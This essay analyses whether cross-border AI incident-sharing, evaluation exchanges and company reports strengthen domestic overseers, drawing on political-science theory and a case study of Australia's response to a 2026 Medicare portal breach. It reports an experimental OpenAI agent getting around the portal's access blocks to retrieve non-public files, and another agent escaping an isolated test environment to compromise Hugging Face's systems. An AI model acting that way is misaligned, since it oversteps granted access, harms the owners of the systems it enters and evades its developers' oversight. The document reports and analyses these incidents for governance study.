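# Whether international information-sharing arrangements strengthen domestic oversight of AI developers

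## What is shared across borders, and who oversees AI developers at home

Governments, public testing institutes and AI companies in different countries have begun to share information about harms caused by AI systems, test results for new models and the risks they expect next. Some of these exchanges have a legal basis, but most are voluntary. Their stated purpose is safety, and they may or may not also strengthen domestic oversight. A domestic overseer is any body inside a country that can question, check or sanction either a developer or the government that deals with it, such as a legislature, regulator, court, auditor, news outlet or campaign group.

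When a company learns that its model has caused trouble in another country, the practical questions are whom it tells and what they can do about it. On 19 June 2026 an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools and little supervision) run by OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the order in which people found out. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. The public learned on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, according to KBIA's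 *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Parliament got the government's emails and text messages on 23 November, after a senator asked for them.

### Four kinds of arrangement

People often use "information sharing" for several different things. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI companies, separates three of them. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and serves learning. Incident reporting is a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, that an event meeting set criteria has happened. Incident response means containing and repairing the damage, and the developer's own teams mostly lead it. Response draws on information but is not a way of exchanging it, which leaves sharing and reporting.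 Two other practices move information across borders, making four kinds of arrangement in all: public institutes exchange test results, and companies publish reports.

**Incident reports** normally go from a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, to a public authority. EU law requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, and where appropriate to national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Serious incidents include deaths, severe harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and major cybersecurity breaches, and a first report is due within two to 15 days depending on severity, as AI Frontiers'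 *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. Signatories must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

The United States has no federal duty of this kind, though some states have passed laws that impose one. Where no law applies, the company decides. In October 2026 OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore immediately once it is confident that an incident has occurred, but it set no deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. The timing of an alert therefore depends on when OpenAI becomes confident. In the Australian case, four weeks passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email.

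A company's report to its own government reaches other countries only if that government shares it. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, says the weak point is that leading companies in both countries do not currently give their governments the information such a channel would need.

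In continuing information sharing, the senders and recipients are often the same group. Under a March 2025 agreement, six member companies of the Frontier Model Forum tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. Membership is voluntary, and governments do not yet take part. The Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

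The Forum keeps information-sharing separate from mandatory reporting because, it warns in its brief, companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. The warning comes from the companies that would have to report, so it deserves some suspicion. But Wei and Heim (2025) came to much the same view in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, after reviewing reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries. They found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims tend to call for opposite designs. People who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes to the body that imposes it. Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each aim. If they are right, regulators will often be unable to use the most candid exchanges for enforcement.

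**Evaluation exchange.** Public institutes in different countries share test methods, access to models or test results. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US testing centre CAISSI (called CAISI until 2026), and their partners in a ten-member international network. None of them is required to share, and an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. The United States and Britain have arrangements for testing models before release. Singapore's agreement with the American developer Anthropic covers evaluation methods, testing standards and incident response, but The Straits Times noted that it brings no priority access to unreleased models. A country can therefore learn test methods without being able to use them on models before release.

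**Published company reports.** Anyone may read these. Journalists and campaign groups depend on them heavily because they are rarely included in the other three kinds of sharing. Most publication is voluntary. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a voluntary framework in which companies describe how they manage risk (New Telegraph, *Leading AI Developers Move To Strengthen Systems Security*). OpenAI publishes accounts of its own models' misbehaviour but lets the affected organisation choose whether to be named. EU law requires some publication, including a summary of the content used to train a model. In August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed enough summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

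The main AI arrangements in force or agreed in late 2026 are these:

| Arrangement | Who sends | Who receives | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious-incident reports | Developers of the riskiest models | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Yes |
| US state reporting laws | Developers | State authorities | Yes, in some states |
| US–China incident channel | Either government | The other government | No federal duty on US companies to supply it |
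| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Public institutes and offices | Each other | No |
| Pre-release testing in the US and Britain | Developers | CAISSI and AISI | No |
| Anthropic–Singapore agreement | Company and government | Each other | No |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six companies | Each other | No |
| OECD reporting framework | Companies | The public | No |
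| OpenAI's disclosure framework | OpenAI | Affected organisations and the public | No |

On 28 October 2026, Singapore also proposed a small, voluntary pilot in which countries would agree on common incident categories and exchange reports securely. The pilot had not started at that time.

Countries have found it easier to join international bodies than to set up routine reporting. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on public evidence up to the end of August 2026. Fourteen had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and sharing evaluation protocols. Seven had them for cross-border risk notification, case sharing and joint exercises, and only six for reporting incidents and near misses. The survey would miss confidential channels, so the low figures may understate how much governments tell each other,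 but information shared privately is of little use to a newspaper or a backbench legislator.

### Domestic overseers and what they need

An overseer needs to know when something has happened, and it needs the power to demand more than the first account and to act on what it finds. Few bodies can do all three alone.

The EU's AI Office has statutory powers over AI developers. It can send a developer a binding request for information, as it first did on 29 August 2026, and can evaluate the model itself if the answer falls short. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator without such powers has to rely on voluntary cooperation. AISI is in roughly that position. It may know a good deal about a model, but it tests under voluntary agreements and cannot punish a company that declines.

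Legislatures get information from ministers, hearings and the press. They can usually call for papers and witnesses within their own country, and they act by passing laws and voting on budgets. Courts hear only the cases that someone brings, but once a case is under way, a judge can often order a company to hand over documents, which most legislators cannot get a foreign firm to do.

Auditors may see a company's internal records, but who learns of their findings depends on whom they report to. In September 2026, the heads of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for external auditors of safety controls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, those auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so they can discover a serious failing without any public body learning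 of it.

News outlets and campaign groups have the least power to demand anything. They rely on publicity and sometimes on going to court, and the EU's new complaint channels help them only partly. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that the general complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on such a model can complain about those duties, and insiders can report anonymously. A campaign group that suspects a developer of hiding an incident would therefore do best to find an insider who can report it.

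Overseers can make up for each other's gaps. A newspaper story may give a legislator grounds to request documents, and those documents may give a regulator grounds to open a case. This works only if the information passes beyond the office that first received it.

### Home states, host states and parliaments

The home state is the country where a developer is based. A host state is any other country where its models are used or cause harm. The home state's courts can reach the company's headquarters, senior staff and most of its records. The damaged systems and injured people are in the host state, which can also threaten to restrict the company's access to its market. Most countries are hosts. In 2025 American developers released 59 notable AI models and British developers released one, according to Stanford University figures that Delo cited.

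How much a host can do depends on its laws, and Australia had few it could use after the Medicare breach. "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models," Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. The government instead set up an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The EU is also mainly a host, with a very large market and now an AI statute. The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* that, a few months before the EU's enforcement powers began, its officials had met with Anthropic four or five times about a model called Mythos without getting access to it.

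It is often doubtful whether an AI developer's home government has the information that a host government wants it to share. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, observed in CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes mostly from the developers themselves. The US government, like Australia's, may still be waiting for developers to provide that information.

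Within each country, the legislature also has less access to shared information than the executive, meaning the government of the day with its ministries and agencies. Hardly any of the arrangements in the table name a parliament as recipient. Ministries and agencies sign the agreements, and companies or foreign governments choose which office to write to. The senders may also require confidentiality. Legislators cannot easily ask for a document they do not know exists, and a committee that can summon a minister usually cannot summon a company executive who lives in California.

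More sharing between countries could therefore leave a parliament relatively worse off, because ministers would be better informed while the members who are supposed to question them would not. The Australian case partly supports this concern, since Parliament received the papers 74 days after OpenAI's email. But it received them from its own government, which suggests that a legislature with a working right to ask for information can catch up once the event is public.

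### Five questions for comparing cases

The same difficulty arises wherever one country's overseers depend on information held in another, whether it concerns an AI model, an aircraft or a company's tax affairs. Five questions make such cases comparable:

1. *Who had the information first?* Whoever holds it first controls the timing and the wording of the first account.
2. *Who received it?* "The government" is too vague an answer. A technical team, a minister, an independent regulator and a parliament will each do different things with the same report.
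3. *Did the terms allow onward disclosure?* Onward disclosure means passing information to someone outside the original exchange, for example from a ministry to a parliament. Under originator control, a rule familiar from intelligence work, the supplier decides whether the recipient may do so.
4. *Could the recipient compel anything?* This covers further documents, access to a model, a repair, a halt or a penalty.
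5. *What changed that would not have changed otherwise?* A meeting or a statement of concern counts for little here unless something followed from it.

Several of these overlap with Wei and Heim's framework for incident reporting in the United States, which also covers who submits and receives reports, whether the law requires them, and what happens afterwards. Onward disclosure matters more when information crosses a border, because the supplier may be a foreign company or government that the recipient does not want to offend.

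The hardest question to answer is what changed. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about hacking by their models in July 2026 before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Four weeks after officials confirmed this, the AI Office sent its first binding requests about safety and security. The briefings may have prompted these requests, but the Office had acquired its enforcement powers only on 2 August and might well have sent similar ones anyway. Cause and effect are easier to trace in Australia, where no security agency had detected the intrusion and the Medicare portal went offline five days after OpenAI's email arrived.

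## Why sharing might strengthen domestic overseers, and why it might weaken them

Political scientists have argued for decades about how international cooperation affects politics within participating countries. Some think it gives voters, courts and campaign groups more power against their own governments, while others think it mainly strengthens the governments. Little of this work concerns AI, and most of it is about why states keep their promises to each other, but much of the reasoning also applies to information about AI developers.

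### Informed groups at home

The political scientist Xinyuan Dai wrote in *Compliance mechanisms* (2007) that even when an international body publishes evidence of who is complying with an agreement, other states often do not use it to reward or punish anyone. Dai therefore found the usual explanation of compliance, that states fear losing their reputation or facing retaliation from other states, incomplete, and looked for the pressure inside each country.

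Dai's *Why Comply?* (2005) models this as a game between a government and the domestic groups whose support it needs. The argument runs in four steps:

1. An international agreement creates winners and losers at home, so some groups want the government to comply and others do not.
2. The government wants to stay in office. It pays attention to each group's electoral leverage, meaning how far that group can affect its survival.
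3. A group can punish a broken promise only if it learns of it, so its influence also depends on its information. A government can safely neglect a large group that cannot tell what it is doing.
4. The government's level of compliance reflects the leverage and the information of the groups on each side.

An international body with no power over a government can still change the result at the third step by informing people who have that power.

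Dai illustrates the theory with the European agreements on acid rain. Sulphur from one country's power stations falls on other countries' forests and lakes, so each government is tempted to let its neighbours pay for cleaner air. Within each country, polluting industries oppose emission cuts because of the cost, while green voters and makers of pollution-control equipment favour them. If Dai is right, governments that signed the same agreement will comply to different degrees, depending on how many votes the supporters of clean air have and how much they know. Acid rain suits the theory well because scientists can measure emissions and compare them with an agreed target.

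Inspections are expensive, and in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002), Dai argued that states often rely on the victims of a breach, who notice it easily and have strong reason to complain. Scholars of the US Congress call this "fire alarm" oversight, as opposed to "police patrols", in which overseers look for violations themselves. It works only if victims can tell that they have been affected. In the Medicare case, nobody in Australia could complain until OpenAI wrote. Dai also distinguished the ability to collect information from the ability to use it, which is especially relevant to bodies like AISI that can test models but cannot penalise their makers.

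Beth Simmons's 2009 work on human rights treaties drew attention to two sources of pressure other than votes, mass mobilisation and the courts. Citizens can organise around a treaty their government has ratified, and domestic judges can hold the government to it, even in countries that are not democracies. But Fang and Stone note in *International Organizations as Policy Advisors* that Simmons treated treaties mainly as something for people to coordinate around, and much less as a source of information. Her work therefore supports a published duty to report AI incidents better than it supports a confidential exchange of test results, because campaigners could not organise around results they had not seen.

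In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik offer a broader defence of international bodies against the complaint that they are remote and undemocratic. They argue that democracy needs not only popular participation but also protection for minorities, public debate informed by evidence, and some way to stop well-organised interests from capturing policy at the expense of a public in which each person has little at stake. International bodies can help with these other needs, though they sometimes reduce participation. Critics who consider only that loss tend to compare international bodies with an idealised version of domestic politics.

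AI regulation seems prone to capture, since a few companies have a great deal to lose and the people who might be harmed are scattered. A regulator that otherwise hears only from developers could gain a lot from a foreign institute's test results. Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, objected that international bodies are highly political and unlikely to improve how democracies work. In their reply, *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics* (2011), Keohane and colleagues said that the effect depends on the particular body, the issue and the institutions a country already has. That seems right, so there is little basis for assuming that any given exchange will help.

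### A test on labour rights

Most of these claims are hard to test, because organisations that share information differently also differ in prestige, money and subject. *International Monitoring and Labor Rights* (Ma, 2025) partly avoids this problem by comparing two committees of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets international labour standards. One committee, made up of 20 jurists, relies mainly on governments' answers to questionnaires about the conventions they have ratified. The other hears complaints from unions, employers' associations and international campaign groups, whether or not the country concerned has ratified any conventions. The ILO has little power to enforce either committee's findings.

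Ma's data cover 177 states from 1985 to 2012. The outcome measure is an index of 37 possible violations of workers' rights to organise and bargain collectively, 21 in law and 16 in practice. Twenty-three countries came under the self-reporting committee's review during this period by completing ratification of the two main conventions, and Ma compared them with similar countries that had not. The reviewed countries' laws improved for the first few years, but their practice showed no measurable change.

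Ma compared each country's yearly change in scores with the number of reports the complaints committee had issued on that country the year before. Each additional report was associated with a small rise, of 0.07 points in the law score and 0.11 in the practice score, after allowing for other differences between countries. The average country faced about six complaints over the whole period. Ma equates the total effect with two reforms: ending the requirement that workers get official permission to join a union, and barring employers from making a job conditional on staying out of one.

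The result for practice is fairly robust. It remained similar when Ma excluded Latin America, where complaints are most common, but was significant only at the 10% level when Ma removed violations known only from the ILO's own reports, which were among the index's sources. The result for law is less robust and appears only after Ma controls for other country characteristics. The comparison between the committees is also inexact, because it measures the effect of ratification for one and of individual reports for the other. Ratification brings legal duties as well as monitoring, and either could have led governments to change their laws.

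In one of Ma's case studies, an international union confederation complained to the ILO about the Chinese government's violent crackdown in 1989, although China had not ratified either convention. By the time the case closed in 1992, the government had supplied the names of more than 100 labour activists and the charges against them. Human Rights Watch and the confederation obtained the list, which soon reached other campaign groups and foreign governments. Ma writes that the list played an important part in the release of many activists.

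The list was useful because it reached people outside the committee that had asked for it. But most of those who used it were outside China, and Ma's general explanation also relies heavily on pressure from other governments. The study is good evidence for letting outsiders contribute information, but weaker evidence on whether the information strengthened overseers at home, which Ma did not measure.

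### Governments at both tables

The case for pessimism starts from an idea in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) that optimists also use. The paper describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables, bargaining with foreign counterparts at one and seeking the consent they need at home at the other, through a parliamentary vote or something less formal. Putnam called the deals that people at home would accept the win-set. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. A small win-set makes agreement harder but can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that parliament would reject anything more generous.

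At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. A faction in each government already wanted the measure but could not get it past opponents. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and let other countries push him into it. American negotiators sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to press them harder on oil. Putnam concluded that neither foreign pressure nor domestic support would have been enough alone. This suggests that information from abroad helps AI oversight most where someone at home already wants to act.

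At Bonn those who benefited were largely people in government. Andrew Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, argued that this is what usually happens, because the executive is normally the only domestic body with a seat at the international table. Its seat brings four advantages:

- *Initiative.* Ministers decide what to negotiate about and when to bring the result home.
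- *Institutions.* Parliaments often have to take or leave a finished agreement, if they vote on it at all.
- *Information.* Ministers learn about the likely effects of a policy and what other governments would accept. Their opponents must find this out at their own expense, and ministers can release the parts that suit them.
- *Ideas.* Ministers can justify a policy by pointing to the agreement of respected foreign governments.

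Putnam and others had stressed that leaders may want tight constraints at home because these help them bargain abroad. Moravcsik thought leaders more often want to loosen those constraints and help one another do it. He called the result an "executive cartel". His evidence came from four major decisions in the history of the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, and from how its institutions worked.

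Control over ratification matters little for AI once an information exchange is running, because incident reports don't need to be ratified. But the advantage in information carries over almost unchanged. A minister can choose to mention a foreign institute's test results only when they are reassuring. Under originator control, the supplier of the results could also forbid the minister to share them.

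Moravcsik thought the effect could reverse where groups outside government have a formal role in the international body or regular contact with it, or where a large constituency cares intensely about the issue. He also suggested that executives gain power in big founding decisions and then gradually lose some of it. That fits the experience of the Australian Parliament, which eventually received the Medicare papers. His four cases are all founding decisions, where the executive's advantage should be greatest, so the effect is probably smaller in routine exchanges.

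He also saw some good in this insulation, because a minister whom lobbyists cannot easily reach may do more for the general public. He developed a similar argument with Keohane and Macedo fifteen years later. But a minister who can ignore an industry lobby can often ignore a parliamentary committee too, which is a problem for oversight.

### Ways in which publicity can fail

Publishing everything would address much of Moravcsik's worry, but publicity has its own problems. Some theorists think it can even reduce effort.

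In *Global Public Goods Provision, Information Dissemination, and Domestic Politics*, Melnick (2025) modelled leaders who work on a shared problem such as climate change. Each leader chooses an effort *a* between 0 and 1. In Melnick's example, the leader gains *a* and loses θ*a*²/2, where θ is lower for more competent leaders. Without an election, the best choice is *a* = 1/θ, so a leader with θ = 2 would choose 0.5. Voters want competent leaders but see only imperfect signs of effort, so leaders choose an effort above 1/θ to look competent.

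An international body then asks the leaders how much they are willing to contribute and publishes the answers. If the answers are truthful, voters know who is competent before they see any results. Extra effort no longer wins votes, so each leader's effort drops back to 1/θ. Total effort is lower than without the agreement.

This argument depends on strong assumptions. Voters in the model care about what sort of leader they have, and once they know that, they learn nothing more from the results. Leaders must also value office little enough to answer truthfully, because otherwise incompetent leaders claim to be competent and the arrangement fails. The argument is most relevant to voluntary AI safety commitments, where a company that gains a reputation for caution by signing a pledge may feel less need to earn it through its conduct. It has little relevance to incident reports, which describe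 what happened.

Information can also mobilise opponents of compliance. Stephen Chaudoin modelled an international body that announces that a government is breaking the rules, after which a group in favour of compliance and a group against it each decide how hard to fight. The announcement makes the most difference when the groups are about equally strong, because supporters who are far stronger hardly need the help and supporters who are far weaker lose anyway. Chaudoin's example is Kenya's 2013 election, in which two leading candidates whom the International Criminal Court had indicted joined forces and won. The indictments seem to have reduced their vote mainly in regions where their support had been moderate. Their vote changed little in regions that were strongly for or against them.

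A reasonable reply to Chaudoin is that those who benefit from the status quo are often fully mobilised already, so a new disclosure may have more effect on their opponents, who were not. Whether this holds for AI probably varies by country. In a small host state, a developer may have paid little attention to politics before an incident, and may then hurriedly hire lobbyists and lawyers.

A warning is also useful only if the government believes it. Fang and Stone considered an international body that warns a government of a crisis. The government can then handle the crisis itself or hand it to a domestic expert. Acting burdens the government but not the international body. If the expert shares the body's aims, the body wants the expert in charge whatever the evidence, so it has a reason to exaggerate. The government knows this and discounts the warning. If the expert is likely to overreact,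 the body wants the expert in charge only when the danger looks real, which makes its warning credible. Warnings also lack credibility if the expert is likely to favour doing nothing.

Fang and Stone conclude that an international body persuades best when it is more moderate than the experts at home, whereas most scholars expect such bodies to do best where they have like-minded allies. They support this with a formal proof and illustrations, including China's growing attention to climate change after a major UN scientific report in 2007. It is uncertain how far the finding applies to AI institutes, because they often exchange test results that the recipient can check, which require less trust than a warning without evidence.

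### When information leads to action

A simple example, with invented numbers, helps to connect these arguments. Suppose that an overseer acts if

*q* × *a* × *v* > *c*

*q* is the chance that the danger is real, *a* is now the chance that the overseer can make the developer comply, *v* is the harm averted if the developer complies, and *c* is the cost of acting. In this example, *v* is 100, *c* is 20 and *a* is 0.5.

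An overseer that has heard only rumours might put *q* at 0.1. The left side is then 5, below the cost of 20, so the overseer does nothing. If a foreign institute's test report raises *q* to 0.6, the left side rises to 30 and the overseer acts.

Suppose the same report reaches an overseer with few legal powers, for which *a* is 0.1. The left side is only 6, so the overseer does not act. Better evidence would not help, because the left side would be only 10 even if the danger were certain. With these numbers, an overseer whose *a* is 0.2 or less will never act, whatever it learns.

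Dai's informed groups are people whose *q* has changed and who have enough leverage for that to matter. Moravcsik worries that *q* changes for the ministry but stays at 0.1 for parliament. Chaudoin's opponents reduce *a* or raise *c*, and Fang and Stone model whether, and how far, a warning should move *q*.

Information can also lower *q*. If a reassuring report lowers *q* from 0.5 to 0.1 while *a* is 0.5, the left side falls from 25 to 5 and the overseer drops a case it would have pursued. Dropping the case saves effort if the report is sound, but sharing has made oversight worse if the developer chose what went into the report.

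The example treats *a* as fixed, which is true only in the short run. Publicity may persuade a parliament to give a regulator new powers, so an overseer that cannot act on a report may still do some good by passing it on.

### When the party watched is a company

Dai's theory needs several changes to fit a frontier developer. OpenAI is not elected, so leverage over it has to come from something other than elections: access to a market, the loyalty of customers and staff, the confidence of investors, or the threat of a fine or a lawsuit. Jurisdictions differ widely in how much of this leverage they have, and the EU has far more than Australia.

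The government's role also differs from the one in Dai's model, where others watch it. With AI, the government watches the developer, while parliament, the courts and the press watch the government. The same report can improve one of these relationships and harm the other. A ministry that learns of a failed safety test may press the developer harder, yet face less pressure itself because nobody outside knows it was told.

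Parliaments and campaigners who demand wider disclosure also run the risk that the developer will send less information next time, because most AI exchanges are voluntary. Unions do not face this risk when they complain to the ILO, because governments owe it reports on the conventions they have ratified.

Ma's main finding may still carry over. A developer's account of its own safety work resembles a government's answers to an ILO questionnaire, and if nobody else can add to it, probably only the paperwork will improve. The people who could add to it include employees, outside testers, organisations that an AI agent has harmed, and businesses that build products on the model, but they often lack an agreed standard. Supporters of clean air could compare emissions with a target, whereas people may only argue about what a worrying test result for an AI model means.

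### What to look for in the cases

If the optimists are right, similar information should achieve more where the recipient has legal powers. The EU should get more from an incident report than Australia did, and aviation regulators, which can ground an aircraft, should do better than an AI institute that works by agreement. Published reports should help people who don't receive confidential ones, and the corporate tax case allows a comparison of the two. Reports that companies write about themselves without outside input should change written policies more than conduct.

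The pessimists' view implies that most information shared across borders would stop at ministries and agencies. Parliaments would hear of it late, often from the press, and ministers would cite their access to foreign information as a reason not to legislate. This pattern would be most extreme in intelligence sharing. Developers would respond to embarrassing disclosures with lobbying, and those that sign voluntary commitments would do little that they would not have done anyway. Fang and Stone's model also predicts that foreign warnings will carry little weight where a country's own experts prefer to leave things as they are. The nuclear case can help to test that prediction.

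Both sets of predictions could come true in the same country, with a regulator gaining power over developers while parliament loses some of its power over the government. The strongest evidence against the pessimists would be a legislature, court or newspaper that used information it could have learned only through an exchange. For the optimists, it would be a regulator that had both the information and the power to act on it but did nothing.

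## Australia and the OpenAI agent that entered a Medicare data portal

Before the Medicare breach, the Australian government had largely decided against special laws for AI. In 2025 it dropped a plan for ten mandatory guardrails on the development and use of AI. It also abandoned a promised expert advisory body after spending almost A$200,000 on the search for members (Region, 2026). In a May 2026 speech, assistant minister Andrew Charlton said Australia had no single AI regulator because the technology would be part of the whole economy, according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026).

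The government's AI Safety Institute opened in early 2026. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton gave it the tasks of evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting action on risks. But developers could choose whether to disclose incidents, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a report in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends.

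The federal auditor had already found a related gap at Services Australia, which runs Medicare. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency could not compel other organisations to tell it about breaches affecting the login details it issues. The auditor recommended that the government consider a way of getting the agency timely notice of such breaches. This would not have covered OpenAI's agent, which took no login details. The agency was also slow to report its own breaches. It had notified the privacy regulator of 165 since 2018–19, and 71% of those reports came at least 50 days after it became aware of the breach.

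### From the breach to OpenAI's email

The agent was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), it was an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June (18 June in California), it got around the access blocks on the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal holds aggregate figures for researchers, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

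OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time. It found the breach only after a more prominent incident in July, when another of its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI reported the July incident on 21 July, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's briefing *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*. The company then began an extensive review of its models' activity, an OpenAI spokesperson said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The review covered billions of past training and evaluation runs and had found the Medicare breach by 12 August.

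By early October, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the search and using about 7,000 specialised processors to go through 50 petabytes of data. Most governments could not run a search on that scale, even with OpenAI's permission. The company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Services Australia had its own logs, which its staff later used to check OpenAI's account, but they had no particular reason to examine them for an AI agent until the email came.

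OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. During that time Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, travelled to California to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other technology leaders about working together on advanced models. The government received no formal notice of the breach until a week after that meeting, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Altman may not have known about the breach either, but direct access to him did not get the information to the Australian government any sooner.

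### No international arrangement carried the news

On the public record, only OpenAI told Australia about the breach. According to the prime minister's account and the tabled emails, the government learned of it from the company's message of 10 September. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, was the most likely to hear from allies, but it learned of the breach from Services Australia on 15 September and contacted OpenAI's Australian staff the next day to find out more. A confidential warning from abroad can't be ruled out, but if ASD had received one, it would be odd for the portal to have stayed online until that evening.

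The channels that might have carried news of the breach existed for other purposes. The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, had produced general guidance on adopting AI agents, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommended to local organisations in July. ASD also co-signed a joint warning about AI-powered cyberattacks within a week of the breach (Insurance Business, *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning*, 2026). Apparently nobody, including OpenAI, knew at the time that an agent had entered an Australian government system.

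The Network does not routinely handle incident reports. The Australian government had intended its AI Safety Institute to join the Network, but the Institute heard about the breach from other Australian officials. There is no public sign that American or British agencies knew before Australia did. OpenAI briefed the European Commission in July, before the date of the company's earliest known record of the Medicare breach.

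Australia is therefore a test case for a host state with no information-sharing arrangement to rely on. Publicity about incidents elsewhere still made a difference. The Hugging Face affair led OpenAI to search its records, and in September news of further incidents overseas made Australian officials think harder about when the public would find out.

### Two weeks inside the government

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September. Services Australia's cybersecurity staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and began testing its claim the following Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed the weakness and rated the incident "low" in impact. They told ASD at 5.26 pm that day and took the portal offline about half an hour later.

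Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, briefed advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, on 17 September. Gallagher asked for an urgent meeting. The formal written submission, sent to her office the next day, again described the incident as low impact and without regulatory implications, but warned that it might interest the media.

By then Gallagher's staff had read that OpenAI was disclosing six more incidents overseas and that it had a timetable for publishing such cases. A staff member asked McDonald whether the Medicare breach would be included. According to Information Age's report on the tabled papers, McDonald texted the minister's office back that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement".

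There was a reasonable case for a delay, since staff were still checking their logs and an early announcement might have been wrong or drawn attention to a weakness they had not finished fixing. But the agreement would have given Services Australia, and not Parliament, a say over when OpenAI told the public about a failure in the agency's own system. The system's security had fallen short of current best practice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*. If OpenAI did agree, the delay was short, because the prime minister announced the breach six days later.

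On 19 September one of Gallagher's representatives asked McDonald whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. McDonald said it had not, because the work so far had been on confirming and fixing the problem, and offered to contact the institute the following week. The representative suggested doing so on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Officials' expectation of questions from Parliament or the press was already influencing what they did, although neither Parliament nor the press yet knew about the problem.

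Ministers chose when to announce the breach. Anthony Albanese did so in New York on 24 September, the day he addressed the United Nations in favour of international safeguards for AI, and he cited the breach in his speech to argue for common standards. This fits Moravcsik's point about initiative, since before anyone in Australia could examine how the government had handled the email, it could present the incident as support for a policy it already favoured.

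### What Parliament found out

Parliament was unusually well prepared, mostly by luck, because it had appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes the committee's remit as wide, with an emphasis on innovation, productivity and the barriers to adopting AI. The committee could take up any AI matter it considered relevant, although it was not set up to investigate an incident.

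The committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October, 12 days after the public announcement. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew in from the United States. The committee would have struggled to force an executive based overseas to appear, so it depended on OpenAI's willingness to send someone senior. Kwon said the company's response "was not good enough" and that it had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the lesson was that it is better to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI's promise to Singapore the same month does not extend to sharing partial information.

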